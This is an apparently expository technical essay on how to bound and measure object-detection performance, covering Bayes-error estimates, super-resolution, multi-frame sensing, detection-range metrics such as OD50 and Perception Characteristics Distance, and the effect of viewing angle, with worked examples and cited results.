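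For each image, the nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar images, five by default, and checks whether their majority label matches the image's own label. If 200 images out of 1,000 fail the check, the upper bound on the Bayes error is 20%. For two classes, the lower bound is 20% ÷ (1 + 1/√5), or 13.8%. The spanning-tree method links all the images into one tree with the shortest total length and counts the links between images of different classes. A high count indicates that the classes overlap heavily, and the count also gives an upper and a lower bound on the Bayes error.

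DataEval advises comparing the upper bound on error with the requirement and attributing the problem to the data if the bound is higher. This can reject a feasible use. If the task tolerates 15% error and the bounds are 13.8% and 20%, the use may still be feasible. Only a lower bound above the tolerated error can rule it out.

For object detection, DataEval crops each labelled box from the image, runs a classifier on the crops, and treats the classifier's average precision as the most that any detector could achieve, since a detector must also find the boxes. A detector might still exceed this limit, because another classifier might do better on the same crops and a detector can also use the surroundings that cropping removes.

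These estimators need images from the camera. *A bound on performance for object detection and classification for machine learning* proposes a way to simulate them. The method takes detailed signatures of each class and degrades them by emulating the sensor's image chain. It then uses distance measures to assess how separable the classes remain and repeated resampling to approximate the Bayes error. The result does not depend on any particular network, and an engineer could in principle repeat the calculation for each viewing distance before building the camera. The bound limits how well a detector can classify objects, but not how well it can locate them. It also holds only for the signatures in the collection, so a bound calculated from clean trucks may not hold for muddy ones.

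All these estimates depend on the sample. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several estimators on artificial data with a known Bayes error. The nearest-neighbour method was the most accurate overall, but it needed at least 1,000 samples per class to keep its 95% range under five percentage points. It needed 2,500 with only four features, and image networks commonly produce hundreds of features.

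The choice of features matters just as much. Computing them from an image can lose information that separates two classes but can't add any, so the Bayes error of the features may be higher than that of the images. If it is, even a correct lower bound for the features could rule out a use that a better network would handle. An estimate can also be too low, for instance if the feature network was already trained on the same labelled images.

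Estimates based on human labels have also been wrong. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, discuss an estimate for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images, based on disagreement among about 50 people per image. The estimated Bayes error, supposedly the lowest error any classifier could achieve, was higher than an existing network's test error. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to the people having seen only the shrunken images, whereas the original labels came from searches for full-size ones.

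### Does super-resolution raise the ceiling?

Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* that no processing of an image can lower the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. This result covers super-resolution software, which turns a coarse image into a finer one that can look as though lost detail has returned. The best possible classifier already makes full use of how scenes produce images, including anything a super-resolution network could have learned about them.

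Real networks fall short of the best classifier, so processing can still help them. Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, in a simple two-class model, suitable processing reduces the error of a learned classifier for any finite number of training examples. For example, suppose two classes are four standard deviations apart, as in the first row of the lesion table, but the difference is spread across 1,000 pixels. With 50 training images per class, their formula gives an error of 14.4%. Condensing each image to 100 numbers, without losing the difference between the classes, reduces the error to 3.8%. The Bayes error is 2.3% in both cases.

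Zhang, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection*, found a similar pattern in simulated medical images. Super-resolution did little or nothing to improve detection by a network that approximated the best possible observer, and sometimes made it worse, but it helped weaker observers under some conditions.

The best-known result for satellite images is older. Shermeyer and Van Etten (2018), in *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, trained detectors for vehicles, aircraft and boats at five resolutions, with and without super-resolution. These are the mean average precision scores for the better of their two detectors:

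| GSD | Original images | Super-resolved to half the GSD |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 60 cm | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 120 cm | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 240 cm | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 480 cm | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The gain was 13% at 30 cm, where the images already held the most detail, and within the margin of error at 120 cm and beyond. The weaker detector improved by up to 36% at 30 cm, from 0.30 to 0.41. Shermeyer and Van Etten compared the processed images with the originals, not with originals enlarged by ordinary interpolation, so some of the gain may have come just from making small objects bigger.

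Two studies from late 2026 do include interpolation as a comparison, and super-resolution's advantage mostly disappears. In *Adaptive and Detection-Aware Super-Resolution for Small Object Detection*, Luncanu and Spînu (2026) shrank photographs by a factor of four, enlarged them again in several ways, and scored a detector on the results by F1, which combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. Interpolation scored 0.529 and three super-resolution networks scored between 0.517 and 0.521, even though the networks' images were closer to the originals. For small objects, the best of four settings of a super-resolution network designed to preserve what the detector needs raised F1 from 0.427 to 0.436. The full-resolution originals scored 0.479, so it closed only about a sixth of the gap.

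Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026), in *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*, examined where the restored detail comes from. A coarse pixel records the average of the fine pixels inside it, so the camera cannot record fine detail that leaves the average unchanged. At least 99.7% of the remaining error in their networks' images was in this kind of detail. The input could not correct the error, and the networks filled in the detail from a learned prior, their expectation from training of what such scenes look like. The share may be lower for real cameras, because the study made its coarse images by a known method without noise.

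The network with the most realistic images restored about 78% of the power of the missing fine detail, but it put the texture in the wrong places, so the detail matched the real scene less well than the output of interpolation did. Across 24 comparisons, super-resolution changed land-use classification accuracy by −1.0 to +3.1 percentage points relative to interpolation, and only seven of the differences were statistically significant. When two images of an unchanged scene differed only in noise or compression, interpolation reduced the differences, while super-resolution made them 1.3 to 1.5 times larger, which could cause false alarms in a system that looks for new buildings. A prior is also unreliable for anything rare, such as an early lesion on a healthy-looking vine.

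### When several frames hold more than one

A ceiling calculated for one frame no longer applies when the system combines frames that carry different information. The simplest benefit is less noise. If a lesion is blurred over four pixels and the drone takes four aligned photographs with independent noise, averaging them halves the noise and lowers the Bayes error from 15.9% to 2.3%, whereas averaging four copies of the same photograph would leave the error unchanged.

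Moving the camera by a fraction of a pixel between frames can also recover fine detail, because its pixels then cover slightly different parts of the scene. Fu and colleagues used pixels 17, 18 and 19 times as wide as those of a reference image and recovered comparable detail without any learned prior. They needed three sizes because some patterns, including their 4 × 4 example, look uniform at two sizes at once. Their method needs a full grid of shifted images at each size, 974 in all, which is feasible for a still scene but not for a pedestrian. It also cannot recover patterns finer than those that survive the lens's blur, a limit that *Multi-Frame Super-Resolution Reconstruction with Applications to Medical Imaging* (2018) also derives.

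Motion can distinguish objects that look identical in a still image. Small targets in infrared images have few distinctive features, and *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) notes that false alarms often have nearly the same brightness as real targets. Over several frames, a real target may follow a path that clutter does not. But the gains can be modest. In *Space Object Detection using Multi-frame Temporal Trajectory Completion Method* (2025), adding trajectories raised F1 from 88.07% to 90.14%. *Lightweight Multi-Frame Integration for Robust YOLO Object Detection in Videos* (2025) reports that extra frames closed much of the gap between a small detector and a larger one, but barely improved the larger one.

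The Bayes error of the whole sequence limits a video system's accuracy, and engineers have to calculate it separately. Collecting the sequence also takes time. A car moving at 55 km/h travels about 5 metres while its camera records ten frames at 30 frames per second.

### Ruling a use out

A performance ceiling below the requirement rules out the use, provided the calculation covers all the inputs the system will have. Suppose a grower needs 90% recall with false alarms on at most 1% of healthy spots. If each lesion is blurred over four pixels, the best possible recall from one frame is 37%, so a larger network could not meet the requirement. If the ceiling is estimated from samples, the grower also needs a confidence bound on it. The remaining options are better images or an easier task. Wang recommends using the drone for an easier task, looking for missing or weak plants from 30 to 50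 metres up, while people check for lesions on the ground. At 30 metres, anything larger than 17 cm covers at least 32 pixels.

A system can fail to meet a requirement even when its performance bound is above that requirement. With a sharp image, the best possible recall is 95%, which is enough for the grower, but a network trained on a few dozen photographs could fall far short of that. The same applies to the drone's easier task. Wang describes the calculated altitudes as only a necessary condition, because accuracy at those heights must be measured on aerial images, and the study used only photographs taken at ground level.

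## Measuring how detection falls off with distance

To measure a network's detection range, testers plot a degradation curve, which shows performance against distance. They group the labelled objects into distance intervals, or bins, and calculate recall or average precision for each bin.

A single score for the whole test set is a poor substitute for scores at each distance range, because it depends on how many near and far objects the set contains. *Foundation4D* (2026) describes a driving model with a mean average precision of 38% on the five main classes in its test data. The score is 52% within 64 metres and 11% between 108 and 200 metres.

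Engineers usually want one number from the curve, a reliable detection distance to compare with the distance the task requires. Different ways of extracting this number can give very different results for the same detector.

### The 50% detection distance

Liu and colleagues compare simulated cameras using a measure they call OD50, the distance at which average precision falls to 0.5. The simulation gave them the exact distance to every car, so they could compute average precision in 10-metre bins and find where it crossed 0.5. OD50 works well for comparing cameras because the curve of precision against distance is usually steepest near its middle, so a small error in the measured precision hardly changes the distance.

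Average precision counts false alarms as well as missed cars, so OD50 is not necessarily the distance at which the system finds half the cars. A detector that finds half the cars with no false alarms has an average precision of 0.5. So does a detector that finds every car but produces one false alarm for each correct report, whatever the decision threshold. Both detectors could therefore have the same OD50.

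OD50 also depends on which cars the testers count. When Liu and colleagues compared pixel sizes, they labelled every car within 150 metres, and the camera with 3-micrometre pixels had an OD50 of 98 metres. For the exposure experiment, they kept that pixel size but left out cars too small for a person to recognize, using a minimum box of 10 by 15 pixels. That removed 24% of the cars, most of them distant or largely hidden. With the best exposure in bright scenes, OD50 was about 140 metres. Liu and colleagues confirm that the labelling rule raised the scores, but it doesn't explain the whole increase because the lighting and exposure also differed.

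Most real datasets have this bias because people can label only what they can see. A curve from such data gives recall among objects a person could see in the image, which is higher than recall among all objects on the road.

### Perception Characteristics Distance

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) models the scatter of a detector's confidence scores as well as their decline with distance. In its example, a detector follows a car on the motorway. Its confidence stays above 0.9 at close range but fluctuates beyond about 70 metres, falling as low as 0.24. A system with a fixed threshold of 0.4 would repeatedly lose and regain the same car. The average score for each distance bin doesn't show this instability.

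Their metric, Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD), takes five steps:

1. For each image, take the network's most confident box with the right label, however low its confidence. Multiply the confidence by the box's IoU with the true box. A box with a confidence of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.7 scores 0.56.
2. Plot the scores against distance and fit a smooth curve for the mean. Jiang and colleagues use a penalized spline, which joins ten overlapping pieces and discourages sharp bends.
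3. Look for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes significantly. Split the data at the clearest change, then test each part again until no more changes appear. For the detector Grounding DINO in clear daylight, this gives changes at 29 and 155 metres, and so three segments.
4. Within each segment, treat the scores as normally distributed around the curve, with one standard deviation for the whole segment.
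5. Find the farthest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen quality threshold with more than a chosen probability.

In symbols, with y for the score, y* for the quality threshold and p* for the probability threshold:

PCD = max{x : P(y > y* at distance x) > p*}

Because of the normal distribution in step 4, the condition has a simpler form:

mean score at x > y* + z × standard deviation

Here z is 0 for a probability of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. (As printed, the method takes the standard deviation of the scores themselves. Their deviations from the curve would be a better choice, since otherwise a steep decline within a segment also counts as scatter.)

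Step 3 needs a fair amount of data. In simulations with 50 images on each side of a change, the variance had to grow about threefold before the test reliably detected the change. Jiang and colleagues average PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds to summarize a network in one number.

### Results from the Virginia Smart Roads

The test data come from a closed track in Virginia where towers can produce artificial rain. A car with a camera drove towards a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian, both one lane to the side, and recorded 1,231 images at distances from 4 to 250 metres. Satellite positioning supplied the true distances. The four conditions were clear daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night, and rainy night under streetlights. Jiang and colleagues give the rainfall as 64 mm an hour in the main text and as 20 and 40 mm an hour in the supplement, so the results are hard to tie to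 a particular intensity.

They tested ten networks without any further training on these images. Five draw boxes around objects, and five trace outlines, a task called instance segmentation. The supplement to *Perception Characteristics Distance* has the full results, and these are the averaged distances in metres for the car, for six of the ten:

| Network | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
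|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (outlines) | 107.1 | 107.0 | 22.2 | 30.6 |
| Deformable DETR (boxes) | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO (boxes) | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| DyHead (boxes) | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP (boxes) | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |
| SOLOv2 (outlines) | 36.6 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 13.0 |

In clear daylight, Mask2Former has the longest distance of all ten networks and SOLOv2 has the shortest. Distances for the pedestrian are much shorter. The longest in clear daylight are 27.4 metres for boxes (GLIP) and 23.5 metres for outlines (Mask2Former). On a rainy night without streetlights, all five outlining networks have an averaged distance of zero. These pedestrian figures may be too high, because the dummy wore a plastic poncho that made it easier to see in pilot tests.

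The ranking also changes with the weather and light. Of the five box-drawing networks, Deformable DETR has the longest detection distance in clear daylight and the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP has the shortest in clear daylight and the longest on a rainy night. An engineer who chose the top network from the daylight results alone would therefore get the one with the shortest distance on a rainy night.

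One car and one dummy are a small sample of the objects a vehicle encounters. The images are also successive views of these two objects, so a few hundred images amount to far fewer independent trials.

### What the averaged distance measures

Mask2Former's averaged distance of 107 metres is closer to an average score expressed in metres than to a limit up to which the model can be relied on.

Suppose one detector scores 0.5 at every distance up to 214 metres, the length of the clear-daylight run. Its PCD is 214 metres for quality thresholds below 0.5 and zero for higher thresholds, so its average PCD is 107 metres. A second detector scores 1 up to 107 metres and zero beyond, so its PCD is 107 metres at every threshold. The two detectors have the same average PCD, although the second is dependable up to 107 metres and the first is mediocre at every distance.

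More generally, if the mean score falls steadily and the scatter is small, the averaged distance equals the area under the curve, which is the mean score times the length of the run. In the published results, this product is within 9% of the reported distance for all ten networks. For example, Mask2Former's mean score for the car in clear daylight is 0.479 over a 214-metre run, which gives 103 metres, against a reported 107.

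The length of the run therefore affects the result. Mask2Former's distance was the same in daylight with and without rain, although its mean score fell from 0.48 to 0.42 in the rain. The rainy run began at 241 metres instead of 214, which probably made up for part of the drop.

Averaged distance and average precision can rank networks differently. On the rainy night, GLIP has a longer averaged distance for the car than DyHead (37.3 metres against 21.5), but DyHead has the higher average precision (0.362 against 0.288 at an IoU threshold of 0.5). Jiang and colleagues attribute GLIP's longer distance to higher and steadier scores and to a shorter stretch beyond 200 metres in which it fails to find the car. In their view, average precision does not reflect this because it is largely insensitive to where along the road the failures occur.

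Another explanation, which the published figures don't exclude, is that GLIP may simply assign higher confidence scores than DyHead on dark, wet images. Average precision depends only on the order of a network's confidence scores, while PCD depends on their size. If an engineer halved all of a network's confidence scores and its decision threshold, the system would behave exactly as before. Its average precision wouldn't change, but its averaged distance would drop by about half. A fair comparison would first calibrate both networks so that, for example, 70% of boxes with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

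### Choosing the thresholds

A single PCD, with both thresholds stated, is more useful for setting a limit than the average, but how useful depends on the thresholds. Jiang and colleagues set both to 0.5 in an example of a "safety envelope" 50 metres long, within which a self-driving system can supposedly rely on the detector. At a probability of 50%, z is zero, so the scatter drops out of the condition and the mean score only has to exceed the quality threshold. At the limit, the network fails to meet that threshold in half the images.

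An invented example shows the effect. Two detectors have the same mean score, which starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.005 per metre. One is steady, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other is erratic, with 0.15. With a quality threshold of 0.5, their PCDs are:

| Probability required | Steady detector | Erratic detector |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 m | 96 m |
| 50% | 80 m | 80 m |
| 90% | 67 m | 42 m |
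| 99% | 57 m | 10 m |

At 50% the two detectors look identical. At 30% the erratic one does better, because when the mean is below the score threshold, a wider scatter puts more scores above it. Jiang and colleagues plot several of their comparisons, including GLIP against DyHead, with both thresholds at 0.3, a setting at which instability improves the result even though the metric was meant to penalize it.

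They also recommend low values, from 0.1 to 0.3, for emergency braking, because they consider finding a pedestrian early more important than precision. This trade-off is reasonable for the quality threshold. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 extends the 50% distance from 80 to 120 metres. The extra 40 metres come from accepting boxes that are less certain or less well placed, not from a better detector, and false alarms increase as a result. The Virginia test can't measure that increase, because it scores only the network's best box in images that always contain the target.

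Lowering the probability threshold for emergency braking is much harder to defend. A value of 0.1 lets the system fail in nearly nine images out of ten at the stated distance. The camera takes many images as the car approaches, but the network tends to miss the same object in successive images. If it misses a person in a dark coat against a dark hedge in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

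High probabilities are harder to estimate with the normal model because they depend on the tail of the distribution. Real detectors often miss an object completely, which produces a cluster of scores at zero. If a detector scores 0.8 in 90% of images and zero in the rest, its mean score is 0.72 and its standard deviation is 0.24. The normal model then gives a 96% chance of scoring above 0.3, when the true figure is 90%, so it predicts a failure rate of 4% instead of 10%. With enough images, measuring the share of images that pass in each bin avoids this problem.

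### The first-failure distance

PCD is the farthest distance at which the detector meets its requirement, even if it fails at some shorter distances. The first-failure distance is a stricter measure. It is the shortest distance at which the detector fails its requirement, so the detector passes at every distance below it.

Here is an invented curve for a detector that needs a recall of 95%:

| Distance | Recall | Passes? |
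|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 98% | yes |
| 20–40 m | 97% | yes |
| 40–60 m | 91% | no |
| 60–80 m | 96% | yes |
| 80–100 m | 95% | yes |
| 100–120 m | 84% | no |

The farthest passing distance is 100 metres and the first-failure distance is 40 metres. Such a dip could arise if the training images contained few people at the size a pedestrian appears from 50 metres away.

The gap is sometimes harmless, because the system has already found the pedestrian at 90 metres and can remember where they were. A test of whole approaches, with the tracking software running, could establish whether this is the case. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at 50 metres was never visible at 90, so the safe limit is 40 metres unless such cases are impossible.

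Recall can also be low at close range in practice. *Seeing Beyond Pixels* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates vehicles using a camera and a handful of radar points. With eight points per frame, the system found 1,117 of 1,260 vehicles, or 89%. Recall was 71.9% below 20 metres, 91.0% from 20 to 40, 93.5% from 40 to 60, and 82.6% from 60 to 100. If the requirement were 90%, the farthest passing distance would be 60 metres, but the first-failure distance would be zero.

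Zhou and colleagues suggest that nearby vehicles are harder to match to radar points because they spread across a wide angle or extend beyond the edge of the image. A designer could therefore set a near limit as well as a far one, using this system only from 20 to 60 metres and covering the first 20 metres with another sensor.

The first-failure distance depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide a gap by averaging over it, and so can a smooth curve like the one in PCD, which has only ten pieces to cover more than 200 metres. Narrow bins contain few objects and may fail by chance. Suppose a detector's true recall is 97% at every distance, and testers place 20 pedestrians in each of ten bins. The chance that at least one bin shows a recall below 95% is about 72%. Testers therefore need a confidence interval before they treat a recorded failure as a real gap.

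For simple detectors, geometry can predict the distance at which failures will begin. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an orchard robot that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to find people by the reflective strips on their safety vests. An equation based on the width of a strip, about 5 cm, and the lidar's angular resolution gives a "guaranteed detection range" of 3.6 metres. In a test on 863 labelled views of people 1 to 8 metres away, the detection rate began to drop at about that distance. The test stopped at 8 metres because people farther away returned too few points to label with confidence, a labelling limit that also affects camera data. No comparable equation exists for a neural network that recognizes people by their appearance.

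### Is distance the right variable?

All these methods plot detection against distance in metres, but the network's only input is an image, which depends on the lens and sensor as well as the distance.

In *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks for LiDAR-Based Attitude Initialization of Rotating Spacecraft*, Bechis, Sarvadon and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a tumbling spacecraft's orientation from lidar data. In simulation, distance seemed to make little difference, with the network's error nearly constant from 20 to 100 metres. They attribute this to how they converted the lidar points into images and to the variety of the training data.

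A simpler explanation is that the simulated sensor's field of view narrowed with distance, so that it always covered the same width around the target, and was always divided into the same number of steps. The spacecraft therefore filled the same share of the image at every range. With a fixed field of view, the spacecraft would have received 25 times fewer points at 100 metres than at 20. In the simulation, distance directly affected only the noise in the range measurements, which grew from 0.3 to 1.1 metres. The result is good evidence that the network tolerates this noise, but it applies mainly to lidars that can zoom.

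Obstructions reduced accuracy far more than distance did. For the most symmetrical of the three spacecraft, the share of estimates within 20 degrees of the truth fell from 88% to 64% when simulated arms or panels blocked part of the view.

Drone footage of wildlife offers another way to separate distance from apparent size. In *WildBox*, Shukla, Meier and colleagues (2026) labelled zebras, elephants, rhinos and other savanna animals in drone videos with three-dimensional boxes that record each animal's position and orientation. They trained a detector on most of the videos, then compared its results on 13 other flights with each flight's conditions. Altitudes across the whole collection ranged from 3 to 80 metres. The table gives rank correlations, which are +1 when two quantities always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

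| Flight condition | Share of animals found in the image | Share of those with a usable 3D box |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | +0.41 | −0.66 |
| Digital zoom (8 flights) | +0.72 | −0.35 |
| Animal's size in pixels | +0.69 | +0.12 |
| Number of animals per frame | −0.59 | −0.09 |

Recall did not fall with altitude. It tended to rise, though the correlation of 0.41 across 13 flights could easily be chance. Recall rose with the animals' size in pixels, which depends on species and zoom as well as altitude. But the 3D boxes were worse on higher flights. A box counted as usable if it lay within half a body length of the true box, measured corner to corner.

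Most of the 3D error was in depth, the distance from the camera to the animal. Zooming in can make a distant zebra as large in the image as a near one, which helps a detector find it, but the network still has to estimate its distance. A distance limit set for detecting an object may therefore be too long for estimating its 3D position.

The evidence for this is modest. The link between altitude and 3D quality nearly disappears when Shukla and colleagues compare 82 short segments instead of 13 flights. Certain species also appeared mainly on certain flights. Shukla and colleagues use the correlations only to describe their data and make no claim about causes.

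For lidar and radar, the number of points returned from an object is similar in role to pixels on target. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) compares roadside lidars and reports that, with one unit, car recall at 20 to 40 metres was only 17% for one detector and 5% for another. Units with 80 and 128 laser beams generally kept a higher recall over the same distances. *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026) reports that lidar detection of pedestrians varies little with distance, because people return few points even at close range. A flat curve therefore does not necessarily mean that detection is good.

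Distance still adds information to point counts, though. *EviScope* (2026) breaks down one detector's recall on 86,252 objects by distance and number of radar returns. At 50 to 100 metres, recall was 69% for objects with no returns and 82% for those with one or two. Among objects with no returns, recall was about the same at 25 to 50 metres (70%) as at 100 to 150 (72%), which suggests the returns matter more. But among objects with 6 to 15 returns, recall fell from 96% within 25 metres to 71% beyond 100.

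A network's accuracy at a given distance also depends on the distances it was trained on. Sheeny, Wallace and Wang (2019), in *300 GHz Radar Object Recognition based on Deep Neural Networks*, placed six objects, including a bicycle, a mannequin and a stuffed dog, on a turntable 3.8 and 6.3 metres from a radar. A network trained on a random mix of images from both distances correctly identified the object in 99.7% of the remaining images. When it was trained only on images from 3.8 metres, its accuracy at 6.3 metres was 82.5%. This may be because the smallest detail the radar can resolve across its view grows from about 8 cm at 3.8 metres to about 13 cm at 6.3 metres.

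In the reverse experiment, a network trained at 6.3 metres reached only 91.1% on sharper images from 3.8 metres. Loss of detail can't explain this result, because the closer images held more information, but they differed from those the network had trained on. The 99.7% baseline is probably too high, since the turntable moved only 4 degrees between images and the random mix put near-copies of many test images into the training set. Sheeny (2020), in *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, later produced extra training images that imitate the effects of range, such as a weaker signal and coarser resolution.

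Engineers still need the detection range in metres because the task's requirement is in metres, but they should also record pixels on target so they can estimate how the range changes with other factors, such as target size or the lens. Suppose a detector on the example camera meets its recall target for adults up to 60 metres, where a person 1.7 m tall covers 47 pixels. A child one metre tall covers 47 pixels at only 35 metres. With the 30-degree lens, the adult would cover 47 pixels at 129 metres. Both distances are sensible starting points for new tests, but neither is a measured limit. The actual limits may differ because a child has different proportions, and 129 metres of air and a different lens may blur the image in ways the original test did not cover.

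## Why viewing angle needs limits of its own

A detection range measured from one direction may not hold from another. On the example camera (1,920 pixels across 60 degrees), a standing person 60 metres away is about 47 pixels tall from the side. From directly overhead at the same distance, the longest visible dimension is the half-metre width of the shoulders, which covers about 14 pixels. A 30-pixel minimum therefore limits the range to about 94 metres from the side and 28 metres from overhead.

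| Camera's angle above the horizontal | Longest visible dimension | Pixels at 60 m | Distance for 30 pixels | Camera height at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (side) | 1.70 m | 47 | 94 m | level with the person |
| 30° | 1.47 m | 41 | 82 m | 41 m |
| 45° | 1.20 m | 33 | 67 m | 47 m |
| 60° | 0.85 m | 24 | 47 m | 41 m |
| 90° (overhead) | 0.50 m | 14 | 28 m | 28 m |

(The table ignores the depth of the body from chest to back, which adds a few pixels at steep angles.)

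No single maximum range fits this table. A limit of 94 metres is too long from overhead, and a limit of 28 metres excludes most of the usable distance from the side. The envelope is a region in at least two dimensions, with a distance limit that depends on the angle. A drone that looks down at 45 degrees can meet the rule at a height of 47 metres, while one that looks straight down has to stay below 28. For an aircraft landing by camera, the region is roughly a cone of positions in front of the runway.

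### Three effects of angle

A detector may do worse from an unusual angle because the object covers fewer pixels, but also because the training images lack that view or the camera sees different features. From some angles, almost nothing that identifies the object is visible. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls such views "accidental" and gives the example of a painting whose structure disappears from certain viewpoints.

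Each effect has its own remedy. A longer lens or a closer approach puts more pixels on the object, more training images fill a gap in the training data, and only a different viewpoint reveals hidden features. To tell the effects apart, a tester can first resample the images so that the object covers the same number of pixels at every angle, then retrain the network on the difficult angle. Any remaining loss in performance is mostly due to which features are visible, or to the network's inability to use them.

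### Buildings from a slanting satellite

On 22 December 2009, a WorldView-2 satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres of Atlanta 27 times in five minutes, at angles from 7.8 to 54 degrees away from straight down (off-nadir). Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) used these images in *SpaceNet MVOI* to test how well networks outline buildings. Their labels cover 126,747 buildings, and they counted a predicted outline as correct if its IoU with the labelled one was above 0.5.

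The ground sample distance grew with the angle, from 0.46 m to 1.67 m, so the raw scores can't show which of the two did the damage. To separate them, Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 m and trained the network again. They also trained it on some angles and tested it on others. These are the F1 scores for TernausNet, the best of their networks:

| Test images | Trained on all angles | Trained on all angles, everything at 1.67 m | Trained only up to 25° | Trained only at 40° and above |
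|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 25–40° | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 40° and above | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

The score still fell from 0.59 to 0.22 when all images had the same pixel size, so resolution explains very little of the decline. The lack of slanted views in the training data explains more. The network trained on near-vertical images scored 0.04 on the most steeply slanted images. Training on those slanted images instead raised the score to 0.27, which is still less than half of what a network can score on images taken from nearly overhead.

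Weir and colleagues conclude that viewing angle, rather than resolution, causes the decline. This is well supported for buildings but may not hold for smaller objects. At 1.67 m per pixel, a building 13 metres across spans about 8 pixels, whereas a 4.5-metre car spans fewer than 3.

Part of the remaining loss comes from the scoring. The labels mark where each building stands on the ground, but in a slanting view the roof appears shifted from that spot. If a house is 6 metres tall and 13 metres wide and the line of sight is 45 degrees from vertical, the roof shifts by 6 metres, and a perfect outline of it has an IoU of only 7/19, or 0.37, with the label. That is too low to count as a match, so the network is charged with a miss and a false alarm even though it found the house. *DragOSM* (2025) measures this effect on newer off-nadir images, where a standard network's F1 was 13.7 points higher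 for roofs than for footprints. Its method, which corrects the position of outlines from older maps, narrowed the gap to 0.95 points. A user who only needs to know whether a building is there could therefore accept a wider angle limit than one who needs its exact position.

Off-nadir angle alone doesn't fully describe a view. Networks trained on north-facing angled views did badly on south-facing ones, and Weir and colleagues suspect that shadows are the cause. All 27 images were also taken on one winter day, so the scores are weak evidence of performance under the sunlight of other seasons.

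A strict angle limit excludes some useful images. *ObliCity* (2026) notes that satellites observe the Earth more efficiently when operators allow wider viewing angles, and that slanted views show façades, which help in estimating a building's height. After Hurricane Maria, a 25-degree limit would have excluded the first public high-resolution, cloud-free image of San Juan, which was taken at 51.9 degrees off-nadir.

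Training on oblique views can widen the viewing-angle limit, but an average score may not show whether it has worked. In *TellusLoom* (2026), removing oblique views from synthetic training scenes raised the average error in estimated height by only 0.05 m, but raised the error for buildings 40 m or taller by 2.8 m.

### Failures scattered through the space of poses

Satellite scores fall fairly steadily with angle, which suggests that their limit could be a single number of degrees. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) found a much less regular pattern for everyday objects. The researchers rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random poses (positions and orientations relative to the camera). They then used Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, to identify each object.

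The classifier was right 83% of the time on ordinary views, but its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3% on random poses. Its confident errors were spread almost evenly over every angle and distance, while its correct answers clustered around a few orientations and at close range. Turning an object 8 to 10 degrees from a pose the classifier got right could be enough to make it fail. A 5.4% change in the area of the object's box could also be enough, which corresponds to moving an object at 30 metres by about 0.8 metres.

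The 3% figure comes from random poses that include upside-down buses and vehicles pressed against the lens, so it does not estimate how often a network would fail on the road. For setting limits, it matters more that failures sat close to successes, so a pass at one angle was weak evidence of a pass 10 degrees away. Retraining helped only narrowly. When Alcorn and colleagues trained an older network, AlexNet, on the difficult poses, its error on the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from familiar classes was still 89%.

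Current models are trained on far more images than earlier ones and handle unusual viewpoints better, but their performance can still drop. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests general-purpose vision networks on viewpoints away from a set of reference views. SigLIP2 and TIPS got substantially worse at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but at those viewpoints it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands, so an engineer can't choose a network by its average performance across angles.

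Changes in viewpoint also have mixed effects on large vision-language models. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well these models judge a task's progress from pictures. When the camera view changed, GPT-5's error rose from 14.6 to 20.5, but it ordered the stages as well as before. A much smaller model's ordering score fell from 84 to 68. Judging progress isn't detection, but *Alt-UAV* (Ryu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable weakness in SAM 3, a network that finds objects from a text prompt. Its recall fell as a simulated drone climbed, and it often missed targets directly below the drone.

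### Faces from far away and from above

Long-range face recognition has to handle steep camera angles as well as distance. IARPA's *Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range* (2025), a summary from the US intelligence agencies' research body, describes BRIAR, a 48-month programme to recognize people from watchtowers and drones. The programme's images are taken from up to 1,000 metres away and at camera angles of up to 50 degrees.

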